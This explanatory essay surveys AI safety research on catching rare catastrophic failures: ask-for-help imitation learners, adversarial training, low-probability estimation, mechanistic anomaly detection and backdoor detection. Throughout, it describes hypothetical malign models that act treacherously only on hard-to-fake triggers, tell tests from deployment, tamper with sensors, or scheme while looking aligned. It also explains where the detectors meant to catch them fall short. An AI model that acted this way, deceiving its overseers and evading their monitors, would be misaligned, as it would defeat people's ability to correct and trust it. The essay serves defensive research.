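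Suppose the imitator keeps two hypotheses about whether the demonstrator would open the vault. The true one assigns 0.1% to opening it and 99.9% to keeping it shut. The malign one assigns 95% to opening it and 5% to keeping it shut. The imitator opens the vault with probability 0.1%, keeps it shut with probability 5%, and asks the rest of the time. On ordinary days, when the hypotheses agree, it never asks.

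As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never opens the doors on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator might also open them when asked, which brings the total probability of the doors opening to just under 0.2%. At any single step, the rule at most doubles the probability of an action.

This protection requires a small $\alpha$. Q has about a million times the weight of P, so if $\alpha$ were one in a thousand, the imitator would drop P and follow Q. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, although designers would have to guess $w$. They prove that the imitator never drops the true hypothesis, with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $w$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\alpha$ is $2^{-30}$, this bound is about 99.9%.

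Their main theorem covers whole sequences of events. Let $B$ be a bad event in the first $t$ steps, and let $P^d(B)$ be its probability if the demonstrator chooses every action. Let $P^i(D)$ be the probability, with the imitator running, that $B$ happens and the true hypothesis is always among those kept. Then

$$P^i(D)\leq\frac{K}{27\left(\log\frac{R}{\log(1+R)}\right)^3}\qquad\text{with}\quad R=\frac{1}{3}\sqrt[3]{\frac{K}{P^d(B)}}$$

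where $K=t^2 s_\alpha$, $s_\alpha=|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24w^{-1}+12)$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The theorem assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it. As $P^d(B)$ approaches zero, so does the bound, which means that a sufficiently unlikely event under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator.

However, the bound falls extremely slowly. With two actions and the values above, $s_\alpha$ is about $6\times10^{34}$. Even for a single step, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is less than 1 divided by a number with roughly 170 billion digits. The simple doubling argument gives a far stronger bound for one decision, but over many steps the doublings can compound, and ten of them could make a bad event 1,024 times as likely. The theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible, but its bound is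 too weak to use.

The rule did better in a small simulation of a travel agency, where the imitator chose restaurants for three clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. But the hypotheses included the true one and none that would predict accurately until a wrong prediction could do harm.

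### How many questions the rule needs

If the true hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$, up to about a million others can weigh as much. Each could agree with the truth until a different day and then disagree, forcing a question that eliminates only that hypothesis, so the demonstrator might have to answer about a million questions. A Bayesian mixture over the same hypotheses would incur at most 20 bits more log loss than the true hypothesis, but the imitator has to ask whenever one of them disagrees, since any of them might be true.

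The limit that Cohen and colleagues prove is much weaker. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\leq|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24w^{-1}+12)$$

Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the right side grows at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w$, which here is about $10^{24}$. The limit also applies to the cubes of the probabilities, so the questions can continue forever as long as they become rarer. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better limit is possible.

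In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post announcing this work, Christiano argued that without further assumptions, the number of queries must grow in proportion to $1/w$. He imagined N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and N potentially catastrophic decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis differs from the rest, which favor the right action. The system can't tell these cases apart, because in each one a single hypothesis differs from all the others, so it has to ask every time. Christiano thought a correct model of a person probably had a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would make the number of queries hopelessly large.

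Cohen agreed that the number of questions was "certainly no better than that, and the bound I prove is worse". But he expected most false hypotheses to disappear quickly, because many would be wrong about the same ordinary things. If each answer eliminated half the remaining weight, 20 answers would be enough for a hypothesis that began with weight $2^{-20}$. After that, the number of further questions would depend on how many treacherous hypotheses could predict as well as the truth and choose when to err.

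Christiano feared that there could be a great many treacherous models. If one is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, adding meaningless bits to it produces about $2^{100}$ treacherous models that are still shorter than the intended one. Cohen thought that many of them would pick the same especially valuable moments, so one question could expose them together. Spreading out their betrayals would exhaust the person answering, but no single model would gain by giving up a better moment to help the others. Christiano replied that if people will answer only a billion questions and face a billion competent treacherous models, they should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery is worth. Cohen answered that the models act first and any disagreement triggers a question, so people don't choose when to ask.

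Cohen's answer works if people keep answering for as long as the system keeps asking. If they stop at a billion, Christiano's objection stands.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that might need far fewer questions. Suppose the designers know that all the malign hypotheses together weigh at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true one weighs at least $\delta$. For a yes-or-no prediction, the system answers by itself only if one side outweighs the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other side. Otherwise it asks. The malign hypotheses therefore can't change any answer the system gives by itself. Each early question eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once only about $\varepsilon$ is left, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more. The total is roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$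 questions, which is about 1,034 instead of a million when $\delta$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-10}$.

Christiano accepted this for people and hypotheses that behave deterministically, but thought $\varepsilon/\delta$ could easily be $2^{100}$ or more. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis at a time, as a trained network seems to, so running enough alternatives to notice disagreement could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. He wondered whether stopping to ask is always safe, since many AI systems might stop at once. If a thief is at the vault door, the diamond could be stolen while the system waits for an answer.

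### Searching for failures in advance

Adversarial training needs only one network. A red team searches for inputs that would make the network cause a catastrophe, and developers train the network until it behaves well on them. This way, the failures happen during training, where they harm nobody.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the limits of this approach with an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Users may come across inputs that the red team didn't consider, or search harder than it did. A malign model may also avoid harmful suggestions on inputs that look like training inputs.

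The red team can fake many of the signs that a model might look for. If the model misbehaves only when the vault's owner is away, the red team can write an input in which the owner is away. But a model could wait for something that is easy to recognise and practically impossible for the red team to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, which can be checked with one multiplication. It might also wait for an event that it can predict from social patterns too obscure for the red team to know about.

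Training can't correct this behaviour directly, because the condition is never met during training, so the harmful output never appears. The condition also adds little to the model, since a capable reasoner could invent it while running. The breaker therefore has a plausible counterexample to adversarial training as a worst-case method. Adversarial training could still remove careless failures, and a malign model that sometimes mistook a test for real use would risk exposing itself.

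### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

A developer who can't find a catastrophic failure may still want to know how likely one is. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the model on $n$ random inputs representative of real use and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so ruling out a rate above $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, that is about three billion trials.

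Low-probability estimation is meant to improve on direct sampling by using the model's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold together. If each holds one time in a million and they are independent, all three hold one time in $10^{18}$. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the rate from about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$. But if a malign reasoner inside the model brings about all three conditions whenever it decides to act, they aren't independent, and the true rate could be as high as one in a million, so the estimate is useful only if it accounts for the reasoner.

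The estimate doesn't have to be precise. The Alignment Research Center argues that a benign model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophe by accident, whereas a malign one sometimes intends to. Even a malign model that is very good at recognising tests should have some small chance of failing to recognise one. An estimate could therefore distinguish the two models without anyone ever seeing that mistake.

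#### What the experiments found

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a simple test of these methods on small language models. The task is to estimate how often a model will rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

Importance sampling methods draw inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weight each input to correct for the change. If the new distribution produces an input a thousand times more often than the original does, that input counts for a thousandth as much. ARC's alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, starts with the scores that the model gives to every token on $n$ inputs. According to the slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, it splits each input's scores into the part along one important direction and the remainder. It then pairs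 each first part with every remainder, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations, and counts how often the target token scores highest.

As of its 2024 essay on tail risk, ARC had not beaten importance sampling with methods that avoid searching for inputs. According to the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that looked inside the model did beat ordinary sampling. This is a mixed result for the malign case, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it has much the same weakness as a red team.

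*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on models with one, two and four layers. ARC had measured the true rates by running about four billion inputs of each kind. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so the rarest appeared only about four times. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts of the scores as independent.

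Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It generates many internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat ARC's on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's method did better. The second comparison matters more when the rare event is a catastrophe, although a method that overestimates enough will make safe models look dangerous.

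The staged method draws its internal states from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to that distribution's poor fit at the extremes. The internal states of a malign model that has just received its trigger might be even more extreme.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) studies a different source of risk, the randomness in how a model responds to a given query. Its approach could catch a model that misbehaves at random, but not one that misbehaves only when it sees a trigger that the query doesn't contain.

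#### From small models to a general method

ARC has since moved towards theory. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output. With the same computing time, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling, and ARC hopes it will be much more accurate for trained networks, which have a lot of structure. In another version of the conjecture, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training. Building it might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

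The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those hundred outputs but draw no conclusion about other inputs without an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's list of forbidden inferences includes assuming that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. A malign predictor's good record in training would therefore have little effect on the estimate.

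The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has so far matched or beaten sampling mainly on random problems. Parulekar and Liu note that its 2026 methods for wide random networks also work for some rare events. Trained networks are much harder. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

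Even a good general method would have limits. A model might fail whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle, and estimating how many inputs solve such a puzzle is computationally hard in general. For a random puzzle with 100 independent clauses, each satisfied by seven-eighths of inputs, a reasonable guess is that about 1.6 in a million inputs solve it. That guess would be far too low if training had favoured puzzles that are easy to solve. The Alignment Research Center hopes to correct the estimate by tracing how the puzzle was selected during training, when that information was available.

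The estimated chance of failure also depends on which inputs people expect. A random 309-digit number has less than one chance in $10^{308}$ of being a factor of RSA-2048, so a model that fails only when given a factor would look extremely safe on random numbers. It could still be almost certain to fail once someone published the factors. ARC says the estimate must include the model's knowledge of future inputs, a requirement it describes as closely related to ELK.

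### What each approach assumes about the adversary

Different adversaries defeat different approaches.

| Adversary | Asking when hypotheses disagree | Adversarial training | Estimating the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048 | Works if a benign hypothesis is among those kept | Fails | Works only if the estimate allows for someone publishing the factors |
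| Errs at random, once in a billion uses | Works on the same condition | Would probably need billions of trials | Could work without a single observed failure |
| A million hypotheses, each erring on a different day | May need a million questions | Has to correct only the network that training produced | Has to assess only that network |
| Causes harm that people can't recognise | Fails if the person would choose the same plan | Fails | Works only if an automated detector sometimes notices the harm |

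Asking for help can handle even the most cunning adversary, because a benign hypothesis would disagree with it whatever the trigger. But this assumes that the learner keeps a benign hypothesis available, which gradient descent may not do. Training several networks might not help if they all acquired similar malign reasoners. Adversarial training works with ordinary networks but assumes that the adversary can't reliably distinguish a test from real use. Low-probability estimation makes neither assumption, but it requires explanations that nobody yet knows how to find for realistic models.

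The last row is the ELK problem again. For low-probability estimation, the detector could be a weaker AI that people trust, and even a poor one could help. If it caught one act of tampering in a trillion, developers could in principle estimate that rate and train the vault to reduce it. They would learn nothing if the detector had no chance of noticing the tampering, or if it raised false alarms about more than one benign plan in a trillion. To make detectors more reliable, ARC wants to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless.

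## Detecting when an output comes from an unusual mechanism

A predictor can forecast a video of a safe diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the room, or because it predicts that a plan will fool the camera. The two videos may be identical even though different mechanisms produced them. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center in November 2022, proposed using that difference. Developers would first explain why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond on data they trust. When it forecast one for a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation applied, and flag the plan if it didn't.

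This method has no reporter, so a human simulator can't take the reporter's place. But people also learn less from it, because a flag shows only that a forecast came about in an unusual way, not what happens to the diamond.

### Explaining the normal case

In a forecast of an undisturbed diamond, millions of pixels form a very specific pattern, in which several cameras agree from different angles and the stone keeps its shape and position over time. One reason the predictor produces this pattern is that training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds stay where people put them. ARC wants an explanation that doesn't rely on the history of training and instead shows how the finished network's weights turn its inputs into the pattern. If the predictor simulates light and matter, for example, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so the light they reflect looks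 the same in every frame.

Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The atoms change, but the image stays the same only because the robber chose a fake that reflects light in the same way, so the usual explanation doesn't apply. ARC argues that this explanation would fail even for a copy perfect down to the last atom. It relies on small disturbances being too weak to move the atoms, whereas the robber caused a huge disturbance and carefully restored the arrangement. A screen over the lens is a simpler case, since the light reaching the camera no longer comes from the diamond.

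The explanation can use the predictor's own variables, and a program rather than a person checks whether it applies, so nobody has to translate it into human concepts. In principle, this avoids the ontology mismatch that caused many earlier proposals to fail.

The method also differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. It would flag footage only if the predictor handled it in an unusual way, however strange or ordinary the footage was. ARC suggests a small example in the Game of Life, with two sensors 50 cells apart along each axis. A glider, a pattern that travels diagonally, sets off the second sensor 200 steps after the first. Two separate gliders could produce identical readings, so a detector would have to examine how the model predicted them.

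### What counts as an explanation

Nobody expects to prove that a large network will forecast stable diamonds, so ARC needs a weaker standard than proof. It modeled this standard on the informal arguments that mathematicians use to guess at unproved statements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) identifies the main step in these arguments. Someone who can estimate the probabilities of two events, but knows nothing about how the events are related, multiplies the probabilities to estimate the chance of both, and revises that estimate after noticing a relationship.

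One of their examples concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. How many pairs start between 10,000 and 10,100? A number of this size is prime with probability of about $1/\ln 10{,}000$, or 0.109. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability

$$0.109 \times 0.109 \approx 0.012$$

which gives about 1.2 pairs per hundred numbers. But the two events are related. If x is a prime of this size, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Other relationships work in the opposite direction, and the corrections that matter for large numbers raise the estimate by about 30%, to 1.6. The range actually contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With an average of 1.6, chance would produce four or more about 7% of the time.

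An overlooked relationship can cause a much larger error than chance. The same calculation for x and x + 1 also gives 1.2 pairs, but there are none, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A heuristic explanation is a deductive argument that also uses presumptions of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a proof before it can give a result, an estimator always gives a number and changes it when new arguments arrive. The three list six properties an estimator should have, including that its estimates for two quantities add up to its estimate for their sum, and that irrelevant arguments make no difference. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores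 a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Someone who pointed out only the relationships that favour twin primes would push the estimate too high, even though everything they said was true. This is harmless in number theory, but an explanation of a malign predictor could be just as one-sided.

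### Checking a new case

A real predictor would forecast a safe diamond for many reasons, and a little tampering might get into the trusted data unnoticed. ARC's check allows for both. Developers choose a small $\varepsilon$ that they are confident is larger than the share of trusted cases involving tampering. The check covers every part of the explanation that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases, since any of these might be the part without the tampering. A new forecast passes only if every one of these parts accounts for it.

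If there are 10,000 trusted forecasts of a safe diamond and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the check can leave out any mechanism that accounts for ten or fewer of them.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Trusted cases | Can the check leave it out? | New case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 9,000 | No | Accepted |
| Locked doors stop a thief | 987 | No | Accepted |
| A steel shutter stops a thief | 8 | Yes | Flagged |
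| Someone tampers with the camera | 5 | Yes | Flagged |

The developers never have to specify which mechanism is bad. However, the check also flags the steel shutter, which is a good defence but a rare one. ARC considers such false alarms manageable, because developers can use a smaller $\varepsilon$ with cleaner data, or ask for plans that protect the diamond in the usual mix of ways.

ARC takes more seriously the case where the AI invents a defence that never appeared in the trusted data. That defence would look as suspicious as tampering, so the check might rule out the cleverness that people wanted from the AI. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there. When a robber fakes both readings, each has a separate cause. The check would therefore look for an explanation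 that covers each reading separately but not their agreement. A genuine defence should have no such explanation, because anything that explains both readings has to include the safe diamond, which also explains why they agree.

Matolcsi, who has since left ARC, describes a later version of this idea, based on the fragility of tampering. If an AI carries out only half of a plan to fool two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest plan to protect the diamond, the thief might succeed, but the cameras would still agree that the diamond was gone. One could therefore use the predictor to predict the sensor readings when only part of a plan is carried out, and check whether they contradict each other.

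Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he sees several problems. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion possible subsets, though he expects an efficient search could handle them. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, leaving out half of its own actions may just mean those people never start. If the robber also attacks the cameras, half of an honest defence would protect one camera and leave the other exposed, so the readings would conflict even though the AI did nothing wrong. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this last weakness and has no solution. He also doubts the idea has much to do with heuristic explanations.

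Matolcsi and his former colleagues at ARC disagreed about how common false alarms would be. Everyone at ARC expected the basic check to raise a flag if a robber attacked with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defeated it with a swarm of its own. Matolcsi feared that a slightly different drill would be enough to raise one. He admits that it is hard even to say what they disagree about, because nobody has an algorithm to test.

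### Two ways to pass the same test

The approach assumes that a program can tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption, and its hardest case comes from a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its divisors. Choose a smaller number a, raise it to the power n, divide by n and look at the remainder. If the remainder is a, then n passes. For n = 7 and a = 3, for example,

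$$3^7 = 2187 = 7 \times 312 + 3$$

so 7 passes. For n = 9 and a = 2, the power is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 9 fails.

Primes pass whatever a is. So does 561, even though 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The explanation starts from a fact about any prime p: unless p divides a, the power $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and so does a raised to any multiple of p − 1. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all of them:

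$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the factors that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a shows that $a^{561}$ and a leave the same remainder. If a factor does divide a, both remainders are 0. Therefore $a^{561}-a$ is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and hence by 561. Unlike 7, which passes because it is prime, 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers, and they are rare.

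In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to the sensors showing a good outcome, primes correspond to outcomes that are actually good, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. Among random numbers, nearly everything that passes is prime, just as nearly every safe-looking diamond in the trusted data is safe. Passing becomes less reliable evidence when someone searches for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes. In an extreme case, the search is for a number above 3 that passes and is divisible by 3. No prime qualifies, so the search can only return a number like 561. Similarly, if very few plans can stop an excellent thief but many can fake the footage, a search for plans that produce good-looking footage will mostly find ones that fake it.

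This isn't a true counterexample, because other tests can quickly distinguish the two kinds of number. For example, if n is an odd prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves 67, and $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

ARC knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but there was no efficient way to tell them apart. But people used the Fermat test for primality long before they found reliable replacements in the 1970s, and ARC saw no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a reliable one. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor without finding anything that can tell its mechanisms apart. The post gives perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

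If no efficient test for tampering existed, other methods would fail too. Gradient descent can't train a reporter to make a distinction that no efficient program can make, however well the training rewards honesty, and people studying the network's internals would face the same problem. In a sense, even the predictor would contain no knowledge of whether its forecast involved tampering. ARC's fallback options include sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. An AI could then fool them only by trying to, and the part of it that was trying might be easier to detect. This approach would work better for a malign predictor that tries to deceive people than for a benign one that a search happens to exploit, although ARC sees no proof that a planner must be able to distinguish its plans that involve tampering from those that don't.

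### When the normal mechanism is already malign

So far the normal mechanism has been honest, but suppose training has instead produced a reasoner that wants influence. For every trusted input, it works out what the camera will show and forecasts it accurately, because it concludes that accuracy serves its aim. For the plan that opens the vault doors, it works out that the camera will show an empty pedestal but predicts a safe diamond, because it concludes that a false forecast serves its aim. The same explanation covers both cases, since the predictor always outputs whatever it expects to bring it influence. Matolcsi raises this objection, arguing that when a schemer finally betrays people, it does so for the same reason that it used to behave well. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case even the betrayal isn't entirely new.

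ARC's answer, as in its paperclip example, is that the predictor's beliefs vary in training but its decision to report them doesn't. The worst-case check, which accepts a forecast only if every qualifying explanation covers it, suggests how a detector could use this. The narrower explanation that the predictor forecasts what it believes also covers all the trusted data, but it doesn't cover the false forecast about the open doors. That would be enough to raise a flag, even though the broader explanation covers the betrayal.

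This works only if the explanation can be split at that point. ARC says that choosing part of an explanation has to be like choosing terms from a sum. If the check could pick out any set of cases, it could flag everything. But if "pursues influence" is a single term that the check can't divide, it can't flag anything the reasoner does. Nobody has given a rule that separates reporting a belief from deciding to report it but leaves ordinary reasoning intact.

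The discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* connects this with the malign prior. A defender of the approach suggested that the search for explanations should learn much as gradient descent does. It would then accept as basic only what the model's training treated as basic, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". Deception would not be basic, because it results from the model's planning. Matolcsi replied that deep learning's preference for simple solutions may not rule out scheming. The search would have to explain scheming reliably even though explaining it does nothing for the model's performance, and he couldn't see where a "non-malign prior" for such a search would come from.

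Correctly flagging an output may not be enough. ARC would shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, but acknowledges that this fails if the shutdown itself causes a disaster, or if people still can't judge the case once they know it is unusual.

### A game with hidden triggers

ARC recommended backdoor detection as a cleaner problem for studying how to detect unusual mechanisms. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost normally on all others. The backdoor mechanism is clearly distinct from the normal one, and anyone can check whether a detector works. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests detectors on deliberately modified datasets, but proofs can settle the theoretical questions.

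Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance draws one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but can differ from the original on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
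4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one-half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The attacker's only disadvantage is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the altered function from the original, since an attacker could just as well start with the strange function and "alter" it into the normal one.

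#### A defender with unlimited computing power

If the defender can compute for as long as it likes, the result depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, take all rules that answer yes to numbers above some threshold. Such a rule can give either answer for one number, but no threshold gives yes to 3 and no to 5, so the VC dimension is 1. If $d$ is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

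$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If it isn't, the defender may do little better than guess.

The defender wins by learning to predict the original function's output. The defender samples the function's outputs on random inputs, uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million. With a million samples, a known learning method predicts wrongly at most 0.1% of the time, and the chance that any of the samples comes from the altered part is at most 10%. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the 10% risk negligible. But if $\varepsilon$ were one in a thousand, any set of samples large enough to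 learn from would almost certainly include altered outputs.

#### A defender with limited computing power

Real defenders have limited time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show that any class of functions a program can learn efficiently from examples, a program can also defend efficiently. The reverse isn't always true. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, a defender can check an input in about the time it takes to evaluate one tree, without learning the tree from examples.

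For the class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient defender exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The main assumption, which most cryptographers believe, is that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. A defender with unlimited computation could still win against these circuits when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so the obstacle is limited computation rather than missing information.

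#### What the theorems imply for the worst case

A network of ordinary size is a reasonably small circuit, so a detector that worked for every possible network, given only its finished weights and the input, would contradict the theorem or refute its assumptions. This is a serious problem for ARC's most ambitious goal. It matters much less for checking a network that nobody deliberately scrambled, because gradient descent may never produce one of the hard cases.

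The encouraging results don't carry over directly to malign predictors. A malign predictor doesn't have to accept a random trigger and could instead wait for the factors of RSA-2048, or for any other moment it chooses. There may also be no original honest function to recover, since the same reasoner can produce both the good forecasts and the bad one. The game therefore leaves out the hardest part of Matolcsi's objection.

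To address scrambling, the Alignment Research Center proposes in its 2026 overview to build an explanation of a model during training, recording each new piece of structure as training adds it. The center accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. If a model learned that some chemical made refrigerators work better but damaged the ozone layer, the explanation would gain that fact at the same time, whereas extracting it later might be infeasible.

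This requires ARC's methods to run from the first day of training, but a developer might want to adapt a base model it trained years earlier. Matolcsi thinks ARC would agree that the plan could then fail, unless the developer was willing to start training again.

### What an explanation has to explain

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and the weights record the result. An explanation of the model's behavior has to assume such facts. But if it can also assume that "the model behaves well when people ask it to", it explains nothing about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi didn't know how to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to assume.

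A related problem is how to divide the search effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A search for good explanations might use its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never uses. It could run out before it reached anything related to deception, or need far more computation than training the model did.

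In 2025, one ARC researcher granted that no realistic application could avoid the problem of unexplained facts, though he expected it to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation. ARC described a more ambitious plan in a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take as given only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to record, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not favor it.

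ARC now imagines a single explanation, roughly the size of the network, that an estimator could use to answer typical questions about the network. The explanation could leave out minor details, because the estimator could work them out by spending more time on a question. This removes much of the difficulty that Matolcsi described, but according to the reply, it also makes the agenda look far more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps.

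Explanations that refer to goals cause another problem. People expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, without needing to know where the food comes from. Similarly, they could expect the vault's cameras to show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to. This explanation applies equally to an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the footage. If the AI builds another AI to do the work, people may have no other explanation. In its 2026 reply, ARC agrees that this is dangerous and makes no promise about systems that an aligned AI might build. ARC would offer the aligned AI the same alignment methods it offers human researchers.

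To make "anomaly" precise, ARC has often studied an easier problem, in which people have a trusted model that is very slow and an untrusted one that is fast, and need a quick way to notice when the fast model gives an answer that the slow one wouldn't. Matolcsi doubts that the slow model helps. For example, the slow model might play chess by examining every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on learned patterns. They may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching parts of one calculation to parts of the other, and a detector would seem to need to do that to notice a deliberately bad move.

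Matolcsi puts the full agenda's chance of success at about zero, though he thinks something useful may come out of it along the way. He reports that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

### ARC's current bet

The central idea that remains from 2022 is the no-coincidence principle. It holds that whenever a computation does something surprising, there is a reason, and that in the right formal language the reason isn't much longer than a description of the surprise. For example, there are 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight possible values of three bits. If a random circuit is equally likely to produce any of them, it has one chance in 40,320 of leaving every value where it was. If a circuit on many more bits did this, chance would be too unlikely to be a plausible explanation, and one would look for structure, such as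 a second half that undoes the first.

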